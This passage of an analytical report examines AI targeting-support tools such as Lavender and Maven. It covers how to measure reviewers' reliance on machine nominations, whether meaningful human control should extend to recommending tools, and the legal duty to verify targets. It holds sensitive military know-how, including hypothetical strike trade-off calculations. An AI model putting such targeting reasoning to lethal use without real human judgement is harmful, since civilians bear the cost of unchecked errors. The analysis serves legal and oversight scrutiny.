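| Net change in correct answers | +12 | 0 |

Schemmer and colleagues measured both rates in an experiment with 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Participants' main mistake was ignoring good advice. Without explanations, they followed correct advice in 30% of the relevant cases and resisted wrong advice in 72%. When the software highlighted the words that had influenced it, the first rate rose to 39%, while the second did not change significantly.

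Both rates exclude cases in which the person and the machine agree from the start, because nobody can tell in those cases whether the person relied on the machine. In targeting, these cases may include some of the worst errors. If a reviewer and a program both rely on an outdated label for a school, they agree immediately, and the error affects neither rate.

Relative self-reliance can therefore be much higher than the error-catching rate. Suppose reviewers working alone would recognize half of all false nominations, and they stick to that judgement 72% of the time after seeing the machine's output. If they approve all the others, they catch only 36% of false nominations (0.5 × 0.72).

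Civilian studies offer little guidance on what rates to expect from trained officers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, and 20 of them used lay participants. Twenty of the 22 also asked people for their own answer before showing them the advice, as the main target-identification experiments did.

### Whether the strike would have happened anyway

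A counterfactual test estimates whether an army would have struck the same target without the tool. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on bail decisions in Wisconsin. An algorithm recommended either cash bail or release without a deposit, and the researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the recommendation. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge saw it and 69.9% when the judge did not.

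The recommendation therefore raised agreement by only about 5.6 percentage points, and it did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. Someone who knew only the 75.5% figure might think the algorithm made most of the decisions. A high approval rate in targeting could mislead in the same way if reviewers would have chosen most of the same targets themselves.

Hiding a score from reviewers would measure how much it influences their review, but not how much the machine's selection of targets influences the decision. To measure that, an army would need another team to search the same data without the tool. Suppose the assisted team approves 180 targets, the unassisted team finds 120, and 90 are on both lists. The other 90 targets on the assisted team's list, half of its total, would then seem to depend on the tool. But two unassisted teams would also produce different lists, so the army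 would need to know how much such lists normally differ before attributing the whole difference to the tool.

Targets that only the assisted team found may be real missile launchers, so a difference between the teams is not necessarily a sign of error. If planners without Maven would also have struck the school in Minab using the same records, the test would show no effect from Maven, but the failure to check the records would be just as serious.

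Reviewers also change as they use a tool. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomized trials addressed this problem. They distinguish the immediate effect of first use from habituation, the further change that comes with repeated use. They also define a "skilling effect" as the difference between people who lose access to a tool after using it and people who never had it.

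For example, suppose reviewers who have never used a tool catch 60% of false nominations. They catch 70% when they first use it and 50% after six months. If the army then takes the tool away, they catch 40%, because they have lost practice. A test that hides the tool from these experienced reviewers would make it appear helpful, since they catch 50% with it and 40% without it. Yet they would have caught 60% if they had never used it. To avoid this mistake, Wang and Baiocchi propose that some people always use the tool and others never do, while the rest start or stop at different times.

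### The records a military would need

An ordinary approval log would be enough for the approval rate but not for most of the other measures.

| Measure | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Approval rate | Every nomination and decision, including names that return to the list after a rejection |
| Review time | When the reviewer opened and closed each file, and which sources they read |
| Share of the field judged | How many candidates the software screened, their scores, the threshold and the software version |
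| Weight of advice, rightly following and rejecting | The reviewer's judgement before and after seeing the machine's output |
| Precision after review | Later evidence about random samples of both approved and rejected nominations |
| Counterfactual test | Recommendations that the software made but did not show to reviewers |

For the last of these, Wang and Baiocchi describe "silent deployment", in which a tool runs in the background and stores its recommendations without displaying them. An army could do this in exercises or with old cases, so that it wouldn't withhold a warning from soldiers in combat. Asking for a judgement before showing the machine's output would take extra time, but the army could do it for a random sample of nominations.

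Establishing which nominations were correct is much harder. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe a similar problem in the bail system, where researchers cannot observe what a person given cash bail would have done if released without it. An air strike may bury the evidence about a dead man's role, and staff have little reason to keep investigating someone whose nomination they rejected. If an army investigates only complaints about strikes, it cannot estimate how many correct nominations its reviewers wrongly reject.

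Exercises can partly solve this problem, because organizers can add nominations they know are false and count how many reviewers catch. If reviewers caught 40 of 100, the 95% interval for the error-catching rate would be roughly 30% to 50%. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, including outdated records that look consistent in every database the reviewer can open.

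## Does the human control standard cover a tool that only recommends?

An army that measures how many false nominations its reviewers catch still needs a standard for how many they should be able to catch. Meaningful human control might provide one, but campaigners developed the concept for weapons that attack without a human decision. The case for extending it to decision-support tools starts from the reasons for wanting human control.

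### The argument for extension

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People must control attacks so that someone can catch the machine's failures, bear responsibility and make a moral judgement about killing.
2. A person can do these things only with enough information, time and authority to reject what the machine proposes.
3. A reviewer of machine nominations can lack all three and still formally approve every attack.
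4. The standard must therefore apply to the conditions under which people approve nominations, as well as to weapons that attack without approval.

Someone who cares only about catching failures could reject part of the first premise, because they would see little reason to insist on human judgement if a tool made fewer mistakes than its reviewers. But *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) argues against autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules of war better than people do. If moral judgement matters apart from error rates, a person still needs to exercise it, even if the tool is accurate.

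The second premise is most open to dispute on responsibility, because a court can punish an officer who signed an approval without reading the file. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) applies the term "moral crumple zone" to people who are blamed for decisions they had little influence over. Punishing an officer who had 20 seconds and no access to the evidence would not hold the superiors who set that pace responsible.

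The third premise is about how armies use a tool. It is false when the reviewer has an hour to check a recommendation, can see the original intercepts, and answers to a commander who accepts refusals. The argument is therefore not a case against decision support in general, and it doesn't show that the rules for weapons would suit software.

### "Extended" human control

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, turn this argument into a requirement. They start with a condition for autonomous weapons from a 2021 ICRC position paper. Under this condition, people must be able to assess whether the weapon's design or the situation restricts it to legitimate military targets, and to intervene if necessary. This requires human supervision, a way to intervene in time or deactivate the weapon, and limits on the duration, scope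 and scale of its use.

A decision-support tool applies no force itself, so the main risk is "epistemic distortion", meaning that the machine's inferences give people a false picture of the situation. The parallel condition for these tools lists four things decision-makers must be able to do. The table applies them to the case of Samir, whose "pipes" might have been plumbing.

| Decision-makers must be able to | In Samir's case |
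|---|---|
| Assess whether the tool's perceptual inferences are true | Read the transcript and check whose phone it was |
| Form considered and well-informed judgements about its recommendations | Ask whether a plumber would produce the same evidence |
| Evaluate the likely real-world effects of acting on its output | Find out who else uses the workshop |
| Filter its information and advice | Reject the nomination, or hold it until someone has watched the workshop |

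Amoroso and colleagues propose three ways to meet this condition. Designers should slow the process down where people make high-stakes judgements, commanders should define who is responsible for what, and training should teach users to doubt the tool as well as operate it.

The condition for weapons calls for limits on scale, but the condition for decision support sets no maximum number of nominations per reviewer. A reviewer could have a clear display, good training and the power to refuse, yet receive too many nominations to make use of any of these. The decision support condition also does not specify how much time reviewers need. An army would have to work that out from evidence such as the share of planted errors that reviewers catch at different speeds.

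Time is central to the extended standard, and Amoroso and colleagues distinguish two reasons people run short of it. Scarcity is inherent when it comes from the situation itself, such as a nuclear missile that will typically reach its target in less than 30 minutes. It is induced when superiors expect people to work at the machine's pace.

Supporters of AI in nuclear early warning hope it will give leaders more time to decide. Suppose a missile takes 25 minutes to arrive and analysts need six minutes to interpret and check the sensor data, which leaves 19 for the decision. If software produces a warning in one minute but people need eight minutes to verify it, leaders have only 16. If verification takes three minutes, they have 21, two more than without the software. Amoroso and colleagues expect verification to be slow because high average accuracy does not rule out a rare false alarm, the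 software can make mistakes that no human would, and its reasoning is hard to inspect.

Their example of induced scarcity is Gaza. They cite an anonymous source who told +972 Magazine that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". They also describe an incentive to accept recommendations. An officer who overrides the system takes personal blame if that turns out badly, while one who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the machine.

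The distinction affects the remedy, because commanders cannot slow down a missile but can reduce the number of nominations or add reviewers. Many cases fall between the two. A militant may be at a known address for only one night, which limits the time for that decision, but the army chooses how many such opportunities to pursue at once.

### "Autonomous in all but name"

A stronger claim is that some decision-support tools are effectively autonomous weapons. On this view, if people approve whatever the machine proposes, the machine has selected the target and human approval is a formality. Blanchard and Bruun draw the usual distinction that an autonomous weapon carries out a general decision people made in advance, while the user of a decision-support tool decides to attack a particular person or object. If the stronger claim is right, nobody really makes that second decision when people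 approve whatever the tool proposes.

Villar's *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (2026) comes close to this position. She does not object to software that only displays the information an army has gathered, because people can still interpret it themselves. She objects once the software decides which features matter and produces a target ready for approval. Her example is a civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities. Such a person loses protection from attack only while doing so, and whether a particular act counts depends on the circumstances at the time, which a correlation between phone records does not describe.

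A reviewer who can open the intercepts and order new surveillance can recover much of the context, so Villar overstates the case when she writes that machine-generated targets prevent operators from understanding it. Whether a tool is autonomous in practice therefore depends on what happens after it nominates a target. For Lavender, the answer depends on at least four conditions.

| What would have to be true | Officers' accounts | Contrary evidence or gaps |
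|---|---|---|
| No person judged whether the target was a militant | Officers had to treat a nomination much like an order | The IDF says analysts examine every target independently |
| Reviewers could not detect a wrong score | B. spent about 20 seconds checking that the target was a man | Other reviews reportedly took from three minutes to five hours |
| Nobody rechecked the target's status later | The remaining check concerned civilian harm | The IDF says a commander decides on each strike, but it is unclear what evidence that commander sees |
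| Approval led to an attack without any further human choice | Officers chose whom to track and marked houses for bombing | This part of their own account counts against the claim |

Even if everything the officers said is accurate, "autonomous in all but name" describes only one part of the process, the decision that a particular man was a militant. By B.'s account, nobody examined the reasons for that decision. But people set the threshold, tracked the man, accepted an estimate of civilian deaths and dropped the bomb. Any of them could have stopped, though they could not have known from a voice check that Lavender had the wrong man.

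The claim could also be true of one unit and false of another. Analysts who spent hours on a target nomination would have made the decision themselves, even if they used the same program as B.

### The Patriot's two modes

The Patriot air-defence system is a clearer example of a technology that can fall on either side of the boundary. In manual mode its operator decides whether to fire, but in auto-fire mode the operator does not.

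The quality of human control depends on more than whether a system is in manual or automatic mode. Bode notes that operators of some air-defence systems have only seconds to authorize an attack. Suppose a Patriot system in manual mode labels an aircraft in crowded airspace as hostile, and the crew has eight seconds to decide whether to fire. Another crew clears the airspace, confirms that ballistic missiles are approaching, and switches to auto-fire for ten minutes. The second crew doesn't approve each shot, but it may have much better reason to believe that it will hit only missiles.

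Manual mode still has an important advantage, because the missile stays in its launcher if the operator hesitates or is distracted, whereas in auto-fire mode the attack goes ahead. If the system has mistaken an airliner for an enemy aircraft, that difference could save the passengers' lives. A human step can therefore protect people even when it is too brief for careful thought, provided that inaction means no attack.

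An army could move nomination software across the boundary in a similar way. It could require a reviewer to approve each name, or link the software to an armed drone that attacks unless the reviewer objects within 30 seconds. The model, the score and the screen could be the same in both cases. Blanchard and Bruun suggest that policymakers look at whether a system's hardware and software can connect it to a weapon, who must authorize an attack, and under what conditions the system operates as one type or the other.

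### Objections and replies

The accepted definition of an autonomous weapon excludes these tools because a human intervenes before the attack, and opponents of extending the standard can cite this. But the definition determines only which systems a treaty on such weapons would cover, and the reasons for human control may apply to other systems too. Governments have used related language more broadly. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, quotes the call to action from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which refers to "human oversight of the use of AI systems" without mentioning autonomous weapons.

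The objection is stronger against copying the weapons rules unchanged. A limit on how long a munition may circle over a city has no obvious equivalent for a program that lists targets. Wood and colleagues warn that criticisms of one type of military AI do not always transfer to another. Supporters of extending the standard therefore have to show that each reason for human control applies to decision support. Amoroso and colleagues do this in most detail for the need to catch failures and say less about moral judgement.

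Commanders have always relied on staff work that they could not fully check. But when an analyst prepares a target's file, at least one person has judged that the man in it is a fighter. If software supplies that conclusion and nobody examines it, no person has made that judgement. *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock 2023) summarizes a related point that Neil Davison of the ICRC made at the 2023 REAIM summit. Davison said that a program may recognize the shape of a tank or detect that someone is carrying a weapon, but that this is only a "technical proxy" for the legal judgement that an attack is lawful at that moment. The comparison with staff work holds if an analyst examines every nomination, as the IDF says its analysts do, but not if the only person involved is a reviewer who merely checks the target's sex.

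Others would blame orders more than software. Kahn and colleagues attribute the use of Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders accepted, and a different commander could have required an hour's review of each recommendation from the same program. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* likewise calls it a myth that the main risks of military AI lie in the technology itself. Supporters of extending the standard to tools that only recommend can accept nearly all of this, because a control standard applies to armies and induced scarcity of time is by definition the result of orders. The objection shows that inspecting the software alone would not be enough, but the software also affects which orders are practical, since no commander could have told analysts to score almost everyone in Gaza by hand.

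A more serious worry is that the standard could become too broad to be useful. Weather forecasts and digital maps also influence attacks, and governments that have argued about weapons for more than a decade might never agree on a rule for every program a planner uses. Even for weapons alone, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) found that single formulas for human control were generally too permissive or too restrictive. One reply is to extend the standard only to tools that nominate, identify or rank targets, and to require more human control where an error could kill more people. Bode similarly suggests that relying heavily on machines may be less of a problem in processing data than in nominating targets.

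That limit would exclude weather forecasts, but some cases would remain difficult. A program that only sorts satellite images for an analyst influences which buildings the analyst examines, even though it nominates nobody. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor* describes how decision-support tools can narrow the options commanders see until the commanders are only "nominally in charge". A narrow rule would be easier to apply but would miss some of this influence.

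### Control or agency?

Some researchers would rather start by studying how humans and machines interact. According to Woodcock, the legal researcher Klaudia Klonowska made three criticisms of meaningful human control at the REAIM summit. It assumes that the human is superior and able to control the machine's processes. It treats the human as an independent judge, even though it may be impossible to separate the person's influence from the machine's. It also tends to reduce the issue to whether control exists, although an officer who has five hours will interact with a tool very differently from one who has one hour.

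Bode proposes human agency, the capacity to make choices and act, as a broader concept than human control. She argues that people who work with AI share agency with the machine, and that either can have the larger share. This draws attention to decisions made long before the final approval, such as how engineers label training data. Nadibaidze's definition of agency also includes understanding and reasonably foreseeing a system's effects. She writes that Lavender and Gospel may have been intended as databases for analysts but seem to have served in practice as target "validation tools". A test based on what a system was designed to do would miss that change.

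The agency approach is better at describing the problem than at setting a limit. It can show that a unit has moved towards the machine's end of the spectrum, but someone must still decide at what point the unit should no longer approve an attack. Davison, who spoke on the same panel as Klonowska, considered a focus on human control or agency critical because it anchors the discussion in people's legal and ethical duties. The agency and control approaches also overlap. In notes for a UN meeting in Geneva, Bode (2026) describes agency as an under-recognized dimension of human judgement and control. *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Nadibaidze and Bode, 2026) offers a toolkit of best practices for policymakers, developers and users. An army could use research on agency to find out where its reviewers lose influence, and a control standard to set how much influence they must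 have.

Other proposals keep part of the concept but change its focus. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) wants the Pentagon to evaluate AI by how, and to what extent, people retain control over the process, rather than by whether a human is "in" or "on" the loop. This suits decision support well, because a reviewer who approves names in seconds still counts as in the loop. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes replacing control with command, partly to ease the tension between the benefits of autonomy and the limits control imposes. For a target list, the change would help only if command included a duty to know how subordinates had checked the names.

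### A sceptic who worries more about the tools

Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, accepts that people must control weapons but rejects the demand for direct control over each attack. He calls that demand a "ban in disguise", because it would rule out every weapon that operates without human oversight, including many long-established defences against missiles. In his view, people can control such a weapon through the limits they set before using it. For example, if an anti-tank weapon cannot distinguish tanks from bulldozers, its user can keep it away from building sites or deploy it only at night, when the bulldozers are parked.

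Wood calls a system "will-extending" if it carries out what a competent user has decided to do. A "will-offloading" system leads people to hand over part of the decision, and his typical example is a decision-support tool. The tool's recommendation comes first and frames everything the user thinks afterwards. Users who come to trust the tool more than themselves then start deferring to it. On this view, an officer who personally approves every strike may have no control, even though a commander who launches an autonomous weapon within strict limits may have it.

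Wood considers the objection that senior officers also set the parameters of a decision-support tool, much as the user of a weapon does. He answers that the user of an autonomous weapon must think through the whole engagement beforehand, whereas the user of a decision-support tool gets involved only after the machine has produced its output. This contrast depends on comparing weapons users who are assumed to be competent and act in good faith with a typical decision-support user who defers to the tool. But a commander could also launch an autonomous weapon with little thought, or carefully limit a decision-support tool to nominating radars that are transmitting inside a small, uninhabited area. Wood accepts that design and training matter and that some decision-support tools do not offload the user's will.

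His account suggests that quick approval might be acceptable if people have tested a tool on one easily recognized type of military equipment and set narrow limits on where it searches. They may then have made most of the necessary judgements before the reviewer sees a recommendation. Advance limits help much less when the tool nominates people, because whether someone is a lawful target can depend on what they have done and are doing now.

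### Where the public draws the line

Article 36's case for human control began with the premise that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) provides some evidence on this from a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people, 1,000 each in the United States, China, Taiwan, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Spain, Italy and Finland. Respondents rated on a seven-point scale how appropriate they found six military uses of AI.

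Three of the uses were lethal: identifying potential targets for future air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. Support was highest for the decision-support use and lowest for the autonomous system, which was the least popular of all six uses in every country. Even so, only in the United Kingdom did its average rating, 3.89, fall below 4, the middle of the scale. (The paper also gives the midpoint as 3.5, which does not match a scale from 1 to 7.)

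The researchers also measured principled opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions. People who held this view more strongly were less likely to support the autonomous system, with a standardized coefficient of −0.17. The association with support for all six uses combined was close to zero, at −0.02. General optimism about AI's benefits predicted support much more strongly in both cases.

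The public therefore seems to draw roughly the same line as the UN talks, between machines that attack by themselves and machines that help people decide. But the survey did not describe how people would review the targets. Someone who accepted AI for identifying air-strike targets may have imagined analysts studying each one, and might have answered differently about an officer who spends 20 seconds on a name. The comparison is also imperfect because the autonomous system was defensive, and Jungherr and colleagues expect that this made it more acceptable than an offensive one.

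A better test of the argument for extending the standard would be a survey that describes the same air strike to everyone and varies only the review. Some respondents would read that an officer examined the evidence for an hour, others that the officer saw a score and approved the strike within seconds, and a third group that no human was involved. If people objected to the hurried approval almost as much as to the strike with no human involved, they would be requiring meaningful control. If they accepted both kinds of approval equally, they would be requiring only that a human approve the strike.

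## The legal duty to take feasible precautions

Commanders who use tools that only recommend targets already have duties under the law of war, whether or not governments extend the human control standard to those tools. The main text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It obliges attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify a target, but it does not mention software, review times or error rates. Lawyers disagree about what this obligation means for someone who receives a name and a score from a machine.

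### The duties in Additional Protocol I

| Duty | Article | What it implies for a machine nomination |
|---|---|---|
| Take constant care to spare civilians in military operations | 57(1) | Covers the choice of tool, its threshold and the number of nominations each reviewer handles |
| Do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective | 57(2)(a)(i) | Check the evidence behind the nomination, and check that forces have found the right person or building |
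| Cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that civilian harm would be excessive | 57(2)(b) | Keep watching after approval and keep a way to stop the strike |
| Treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt | 50(1) | Do not attack while the doubt remains |
| Presume in case of doubt that a normally civilian object is not in military use | 52(3) | Applies to houses and schools, which the article names |

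The duty to verify falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". That would include a senior officer who sets the pace of review as well as the officer who approves a name.

Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, argues that this duty covers every stage at which a civilian could become a target by mistake. An army decides which groups it may lawfully attack, then chooses a method for recognizing their members and the features that the method looks for. It then classifies particular people and finally locates them. Care at one stage does not make up for carelessness at another. In Wolf's example, lawyers correctly identify a factory as a military objective, but pilots fly so high for their own safety that they bomb a similar civilian factory. By the same reasoning, carefully checking Lavender's scores would not excuse bombing a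 house without confirming that the targeted man was inside.

The Protocol does not define how much doubt triggers the presumption of civilian status. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) rejects the idea that one fixed level of certainty is enough for every attack. An army therefore can't comply simply by setting a tool's threshold at 0.8 or 0.9. But if the evidence makes it 34% likely that Samir supplies rocket crews, he is probably a civilian, and an attack on him would be hard to reconcile with any reading of Article 50(1).

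### States outside the treaty

More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but the United States signed it without ratifying it and Israel never signed. Customary law, the rules that states follow out of a sense of legal obligation, still binds both. The ICRC's 2005 study lists constant care, verification and the duty to cancel or suspend an attack as customary rules. Wolf calls the verification rule only "likely" customary, in civil wars as well as wars between states.

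The presumption of civilian status is more contested. The US Defense Department used to deny in its law of war manual that customary law contained such a presumption. Since July 2023, it has instructed commanders in the manual to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. Israel's Supreme Court ruled in a 2006 case on targeted killings that the army needs thoroughly verified information before it attacks a civilian for taking part in hostilities, and that it must verify carefully when in doubt. Either state would find it hard to argue that its forces may attack people without first trying to establish their status.

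### Feasibility and the reasonable commander

Lawyers usually define "feasible" as practicable or practically possible, taking account of humanitarian and military considerations. The ICRC's online casebook lists factors that may matter, including the importance and urgency of destroying the target, the accuracy of the available weapons, how close civilians are, and the safety of the attacker's own forces.

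Wolf interprets this definition to mean that a precaution is feasible if its benefit to civilians outweighs its military drawbacks, such as delay, extra staff or missed targets. This test gives armies more latitude than most rules of war do. For example, commanders may not deliberately attack civilians, even if sparing them would hinder an operation. The test also makes the duty hard to enforce, because the army that would face the drawbacks usually judges whether the benefit outweighs them.

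Courts and lawyers judge such decisions by asking what a reasonable commander would have decided in the same circumstances, meaning one who was competent and honest and made reasonable use of the information available at the time. A commander does not break the law merely because a strike turns out badly, but is expected to look for information that is easy to obtain. For the school in Minab, an investigator would ask what the approving officer saw on the screen, and also whether planners could reasonably have found the school's website or compared satellite images before the attack.

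### What a commander must know about a tool's errors

According to Wolf, the first precaution is to measure how many of a tool's nominations are false. Without that figure, nobody can judge whether further precautions are justified. He imagines a model that would halve the share of false nominations but take longer to run. Out of 1,000 nominations, it would prevent 100 false ones if the current share is 20%, but only five if it is 1%. The law could require accepting the delay in the first case but not in the second.

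A very high error rate could make the method itself unlawful. Wolf writes that using a tool may amount to an indiscriminate attack if it nominates many civilians and reviewers do not catch the errors. He gives no percentage at which this would happen, and there is none in the Protocol.

A reasonable commander would need to know the tool's error rate at the current threshold and for the current population, what the testers counted as a correct nomination, and how many errors reviewers usually catch. The commander does not need to understand the model's mathematics, just as a pilot does not need to be able to build a radar. The ICRC's April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* recommends that developers retest a tool when its use or function changes, and that users receive a record of the limits of its testing.

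By this standard, the reported check of several hundred Lavender nominations counts partly in the army's favour, because it was an attempt to measure errors. The check would not have been enough if the army later lowered the threshold without repeating it. An officer would also still have a duty to verify each man nominated, whatever the average error rate.

### Can a machine's output count as verification?

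Blanchard and Bruun report broad agreement that people may use automated tools to inform legal judgements, and that this reliance has limits. Some specialists in military law argue that the rules on precautions do not require human judgement in targeting at all, and that governments have never agreed that they do.

The ICRC takes a stricter view. In its submission, it recommends that users never treat a tool's output as the sole basis for a legal assessment, and that they cross-check it against all other reasonably available intelligence. These recommendations are preliminary and not binding, but they rest on the existing duty to do everything feasible, and consulting another source is usually feasible when one is available.

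An output helps to verify a target only if it adds new evidence. If a program nominates a man from his phone records, running it again on the same records cannot verify the nomination, but a separate program that recognizes a rocket launcher in new video of his yard could.

The features a program detects also matter. Wolf distinguishes the features that make someone a lawful target from "proxy features" that merely tend to accompany them. Carrying munitions for an armed group could be a feature of the first kind, while frequently changing phones is a proxy. A uniform is also a proxy, but in a conventional war it is reliable enough that soldiers can normally act on it. Several weak proxies can also be informative together. In Wolf's hypothetical example, a person who shows all ten proxy features has a 90% probability of being a target, while one who shows nine may have a probability of only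 75% or 80%.

Human reviewers can add information in two ways, according to Wolf. They can look at the data the tool used and ask whether its conclusion seems plausible, or they can check a feature the tool did not use. Officers who listened to a voice to confirm that Lavender's target was a man used the second method, but this check added little. If 100 of 1,000 nominations were false and five of those 100 were women, the check would reduce the share of false nominations only from 10% to about 9.5%. Having a human perform a check therefore does not in itself satisfy the duty.

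### When the attacker creates the time pressure

Giving reviewers more time is a military disadvantage because the same staff then process fewer targets. Wolf accepts that armies may take this into account. An army could argue that a longer review is not feasible when its software produces 1,000 nominations a day.

If that argument always succeeded, an army could reduce its legal duty by buying faster software. The better reading is that the attacker has to show what it would lose by waiting. If a launcher may fire on a town within minutes, people could die if the attacker waits. If a suspected junior militant will probably be at the same address next week, the army would lose much less by checking for another day, even if it has a daily quota to meet.

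The duty also covers earlier decisions, because constant care applies to military operations as a whole. The eight reviewers in the earlier example could properly check only 256 nominations a day. If they receive 1,000, their commander can leave 744 unapproved, add reviewers or raise the threshold instead of shortening every review to under four minutes. An officer who has 20 seconds for a review may have done everything feasible in that position even though the superior who set the pace has not.

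The Protocol does not expressly settle this point, and a military lawyer could answer that speed has value in war. Striking many air defences on the first night may protect aircrews and shorten the campaign. That is a good reason to accept some shorter checks, but only for targets whose rapid destruction serves the plan. Dorsey warns that very long lists can create so much time pressure that staff skip verification. The ICRC recommends "tactical patience", which can mean deliberately slowing the process at certain points. Both are more concerned with time pressure created by superiors than with the unavoidable time pressure of an incoming missile.

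### When a tool verifies better than people

The duty can also favour using AI. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the international tribunal in The Hague said that commanders must direct their forces to use "available technical means to properly identify targets" (quoted by Wolf). NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during that campaign after mistaking it for another building.

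Wolf sees no intrinsic reason why a method that uses AI must make more errors than one that relies on people alone. If an army has a tool that can reliably identify schools in satellite images within a few seconds, a commander would have trouble explaining why nobody used it before bombing a building. The ICRC similarly urges armed forces to consider tools that track civilians or recognize protective emblems.

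A legal duty to use a tool would not usually require a military to replace people with it. Suppose reviewers miss 40 of 100 false nominations, a checking tool misses 30, and their errors are independent. Together they would miss 12 (100 × 0.4 × 0.3). Using both may cause more valid targets to be rejected, which is a military disadvantage, but the benefit to civilians is large. If the tool and the reviewers rely on the same outdated database, their errors are not independent and the benefit shrinks.

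The duty also depends on the means available to an army. An army without an AI targeting tool does not break the law by relying on careful analysts. Before replacing such analysts with a tool, an army needs evidence that the tool does better on the same kind of case.

### A planned strike with days available

In Samir's case, the army could strike his workshop at any time in the next two weeks. The file contains one ambiguous intercept, which two agencies have reported separately. Almost every check is feasible. Staff can read the original transcript, confirm who uses the phone and find out whether Samir is a plumber. They can also watch the workshop for a week.

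In the earlier calculation, the intercepted call made it 9% likely that Samir supplied rocket crews, and surveillance that found signs of rocket parts at the workshop raised this to 45%. He would still be slightly more likely to be innocent, so the army would have to keep investigating. If an informant who knew nothing of the call also named him, and such a report were five times as likely for a supplier as for anyone else, the probability would rise to about 80%.

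A lawyer would then have to decide whether supplying rockets made Samir a lawful target, and for how long. A civilian loses protection only while taking a direct part in hostilities, so the lawyer could not decide this from past deliveries alone, even if they were certain. If the workshop were the target, staff would also have to look for a time of day or a weapon that would spare the neighbours.

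Someone has to check the target again on the day of the strike. If a camera shows children entering the workshop, the operator may have to suspend the attack, even though a commander approved it that morning based on last week's file.

### A fleeting target with minutes available

Suppose software flags a vehicle as a mobile missile launcher that may fire within ten minutes. The crew can't watch it for a week, but they can still examine live video, check a map of schools and hospitals, look for people nearby and choose the smallest weapon that would work.

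Even a short delay can be valuable. In a hypothetical set of 100 similar alerts, 70 are launchers and 30 are civilian lorries. A second drone could take a closer look within two minutes and would correctly clear 27 of the lorries, but seven launchers would escape during the delay.

| | Strike at once | Wait two minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers hit | 70 | 63 |
| Lorries hit | 30 | 3 |
| Launchers that escape | 0 | 7 |

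Most reasonable commanders would probably wait, unless the seven launchers were likely to cause a catastrophe. If the drone needed 20 minutes, the closer look would not be feasible. The commander would then have to decide whether a 30% chance that the vehicle is a lorry leaves too much doubt to attack, because urgency can excuse a missing check but does not make a lorry a military objective.

The army must meet much of this duty before the alert. It can test the software on lorries as well as launchers, update its map of protected sites and decide who has authority to stop an attack. A commander who has only minutes to decide depends on that preparation, and the lack of time is a weak excuse if the army had months to prepare and did nothing.

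### Proportionality and numbers

Even after an army has verified a target and tried to reduce the harm, it must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Dorsey argues that numerical tools can displace the judgement this requires. In the 2025 policy note, Dorsey describes how a commander can anchor on a casualty estimate and adjust too little when new information arrives. Officers who repeatedly accept such estimates may also lose the skill of making their own.

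In *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* (2026), Dorsey traces military reliance on numbers to the Vietnam War. During the war, American officials rated the security of villages with the Hamlet Evaluation System, which combined measures such as enemy presence and government control. The ratings looked precise, but they depended on subjective and sometimes manipulated reports. Dorsey argues that AI can spread this existing habit faster and on a larger scale.

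The 2026 article also argues that an army must exhaust its precautions before and during the assessment of proportionality. Suppose an officer is authorized to approve strikes expected to kill up to 20 civilians, and software predicts 12 deaths. The officer might approve the strike because 12 is below the limit. But if waiting until evening would reduce the expected deaths to two, the law requires the officer to consider waiting first, whatever the limit is.

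A commander needs an estimate of how many people are in a building to judge proportionality well. Dorsey argues that such numbers crowd out judgement, largely on legal and historical grounds, with support from research on bias in other settings. Nobody has compared the proportionality decisions of commanders who see a number with those of commanders who don't.

The legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock distinguishes tools that could supply information, such as the number of people in a building, from tools that could recommend whether an attack is proportionate. Woodcock considers the second kind unfit for the purpose. A machine can apply a rule such as a speed limit, but proportionality is a standard that requires someone to weigh human lives against military advantage, which have no common unit. If two strikes were each expected to kill ten civilians, but one would stop a missile attack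 on a city and the other would kill a junior militant, a reasonable commander could approve the first and reject the second.

A program could learn from past cases to treat these two strikes differently. Woodcock would reply that the program matches a new case to patterns in old ones, when the law calls for a judgement about the case at hand. This objection is weaker against software that only warns a commander that harm may be excessive than against software that clears attacks, because a commander who receives a warning must still make the judgement before anyone attacks. Woodcock also cautions that even tools that only supply information can shape a decision, since they determine which facts the commander sees.

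### Whether existing law is enough

Israel and some lawyers argue that critics focus too much on the software. As Wolf summarizes their position, critics should look at the whole targeting process, in which people verify targets just as they would without AI. Wolf also quotes Schmitt, a former US Air Force lawyer, who says an analyst "could perform the same task manually", though usually more slowly and less comprehensively. On this view, existing rules already cover these tools.

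The argument is persuasive about what the rules require. Under existing law, a commander who orders 20-second checks for strikes that could wait a week can violate the duty to verify. But much of the promised increase in speed disappears if people verify each target as thoroughly as before, and the comparison with the older process fails if they don't.

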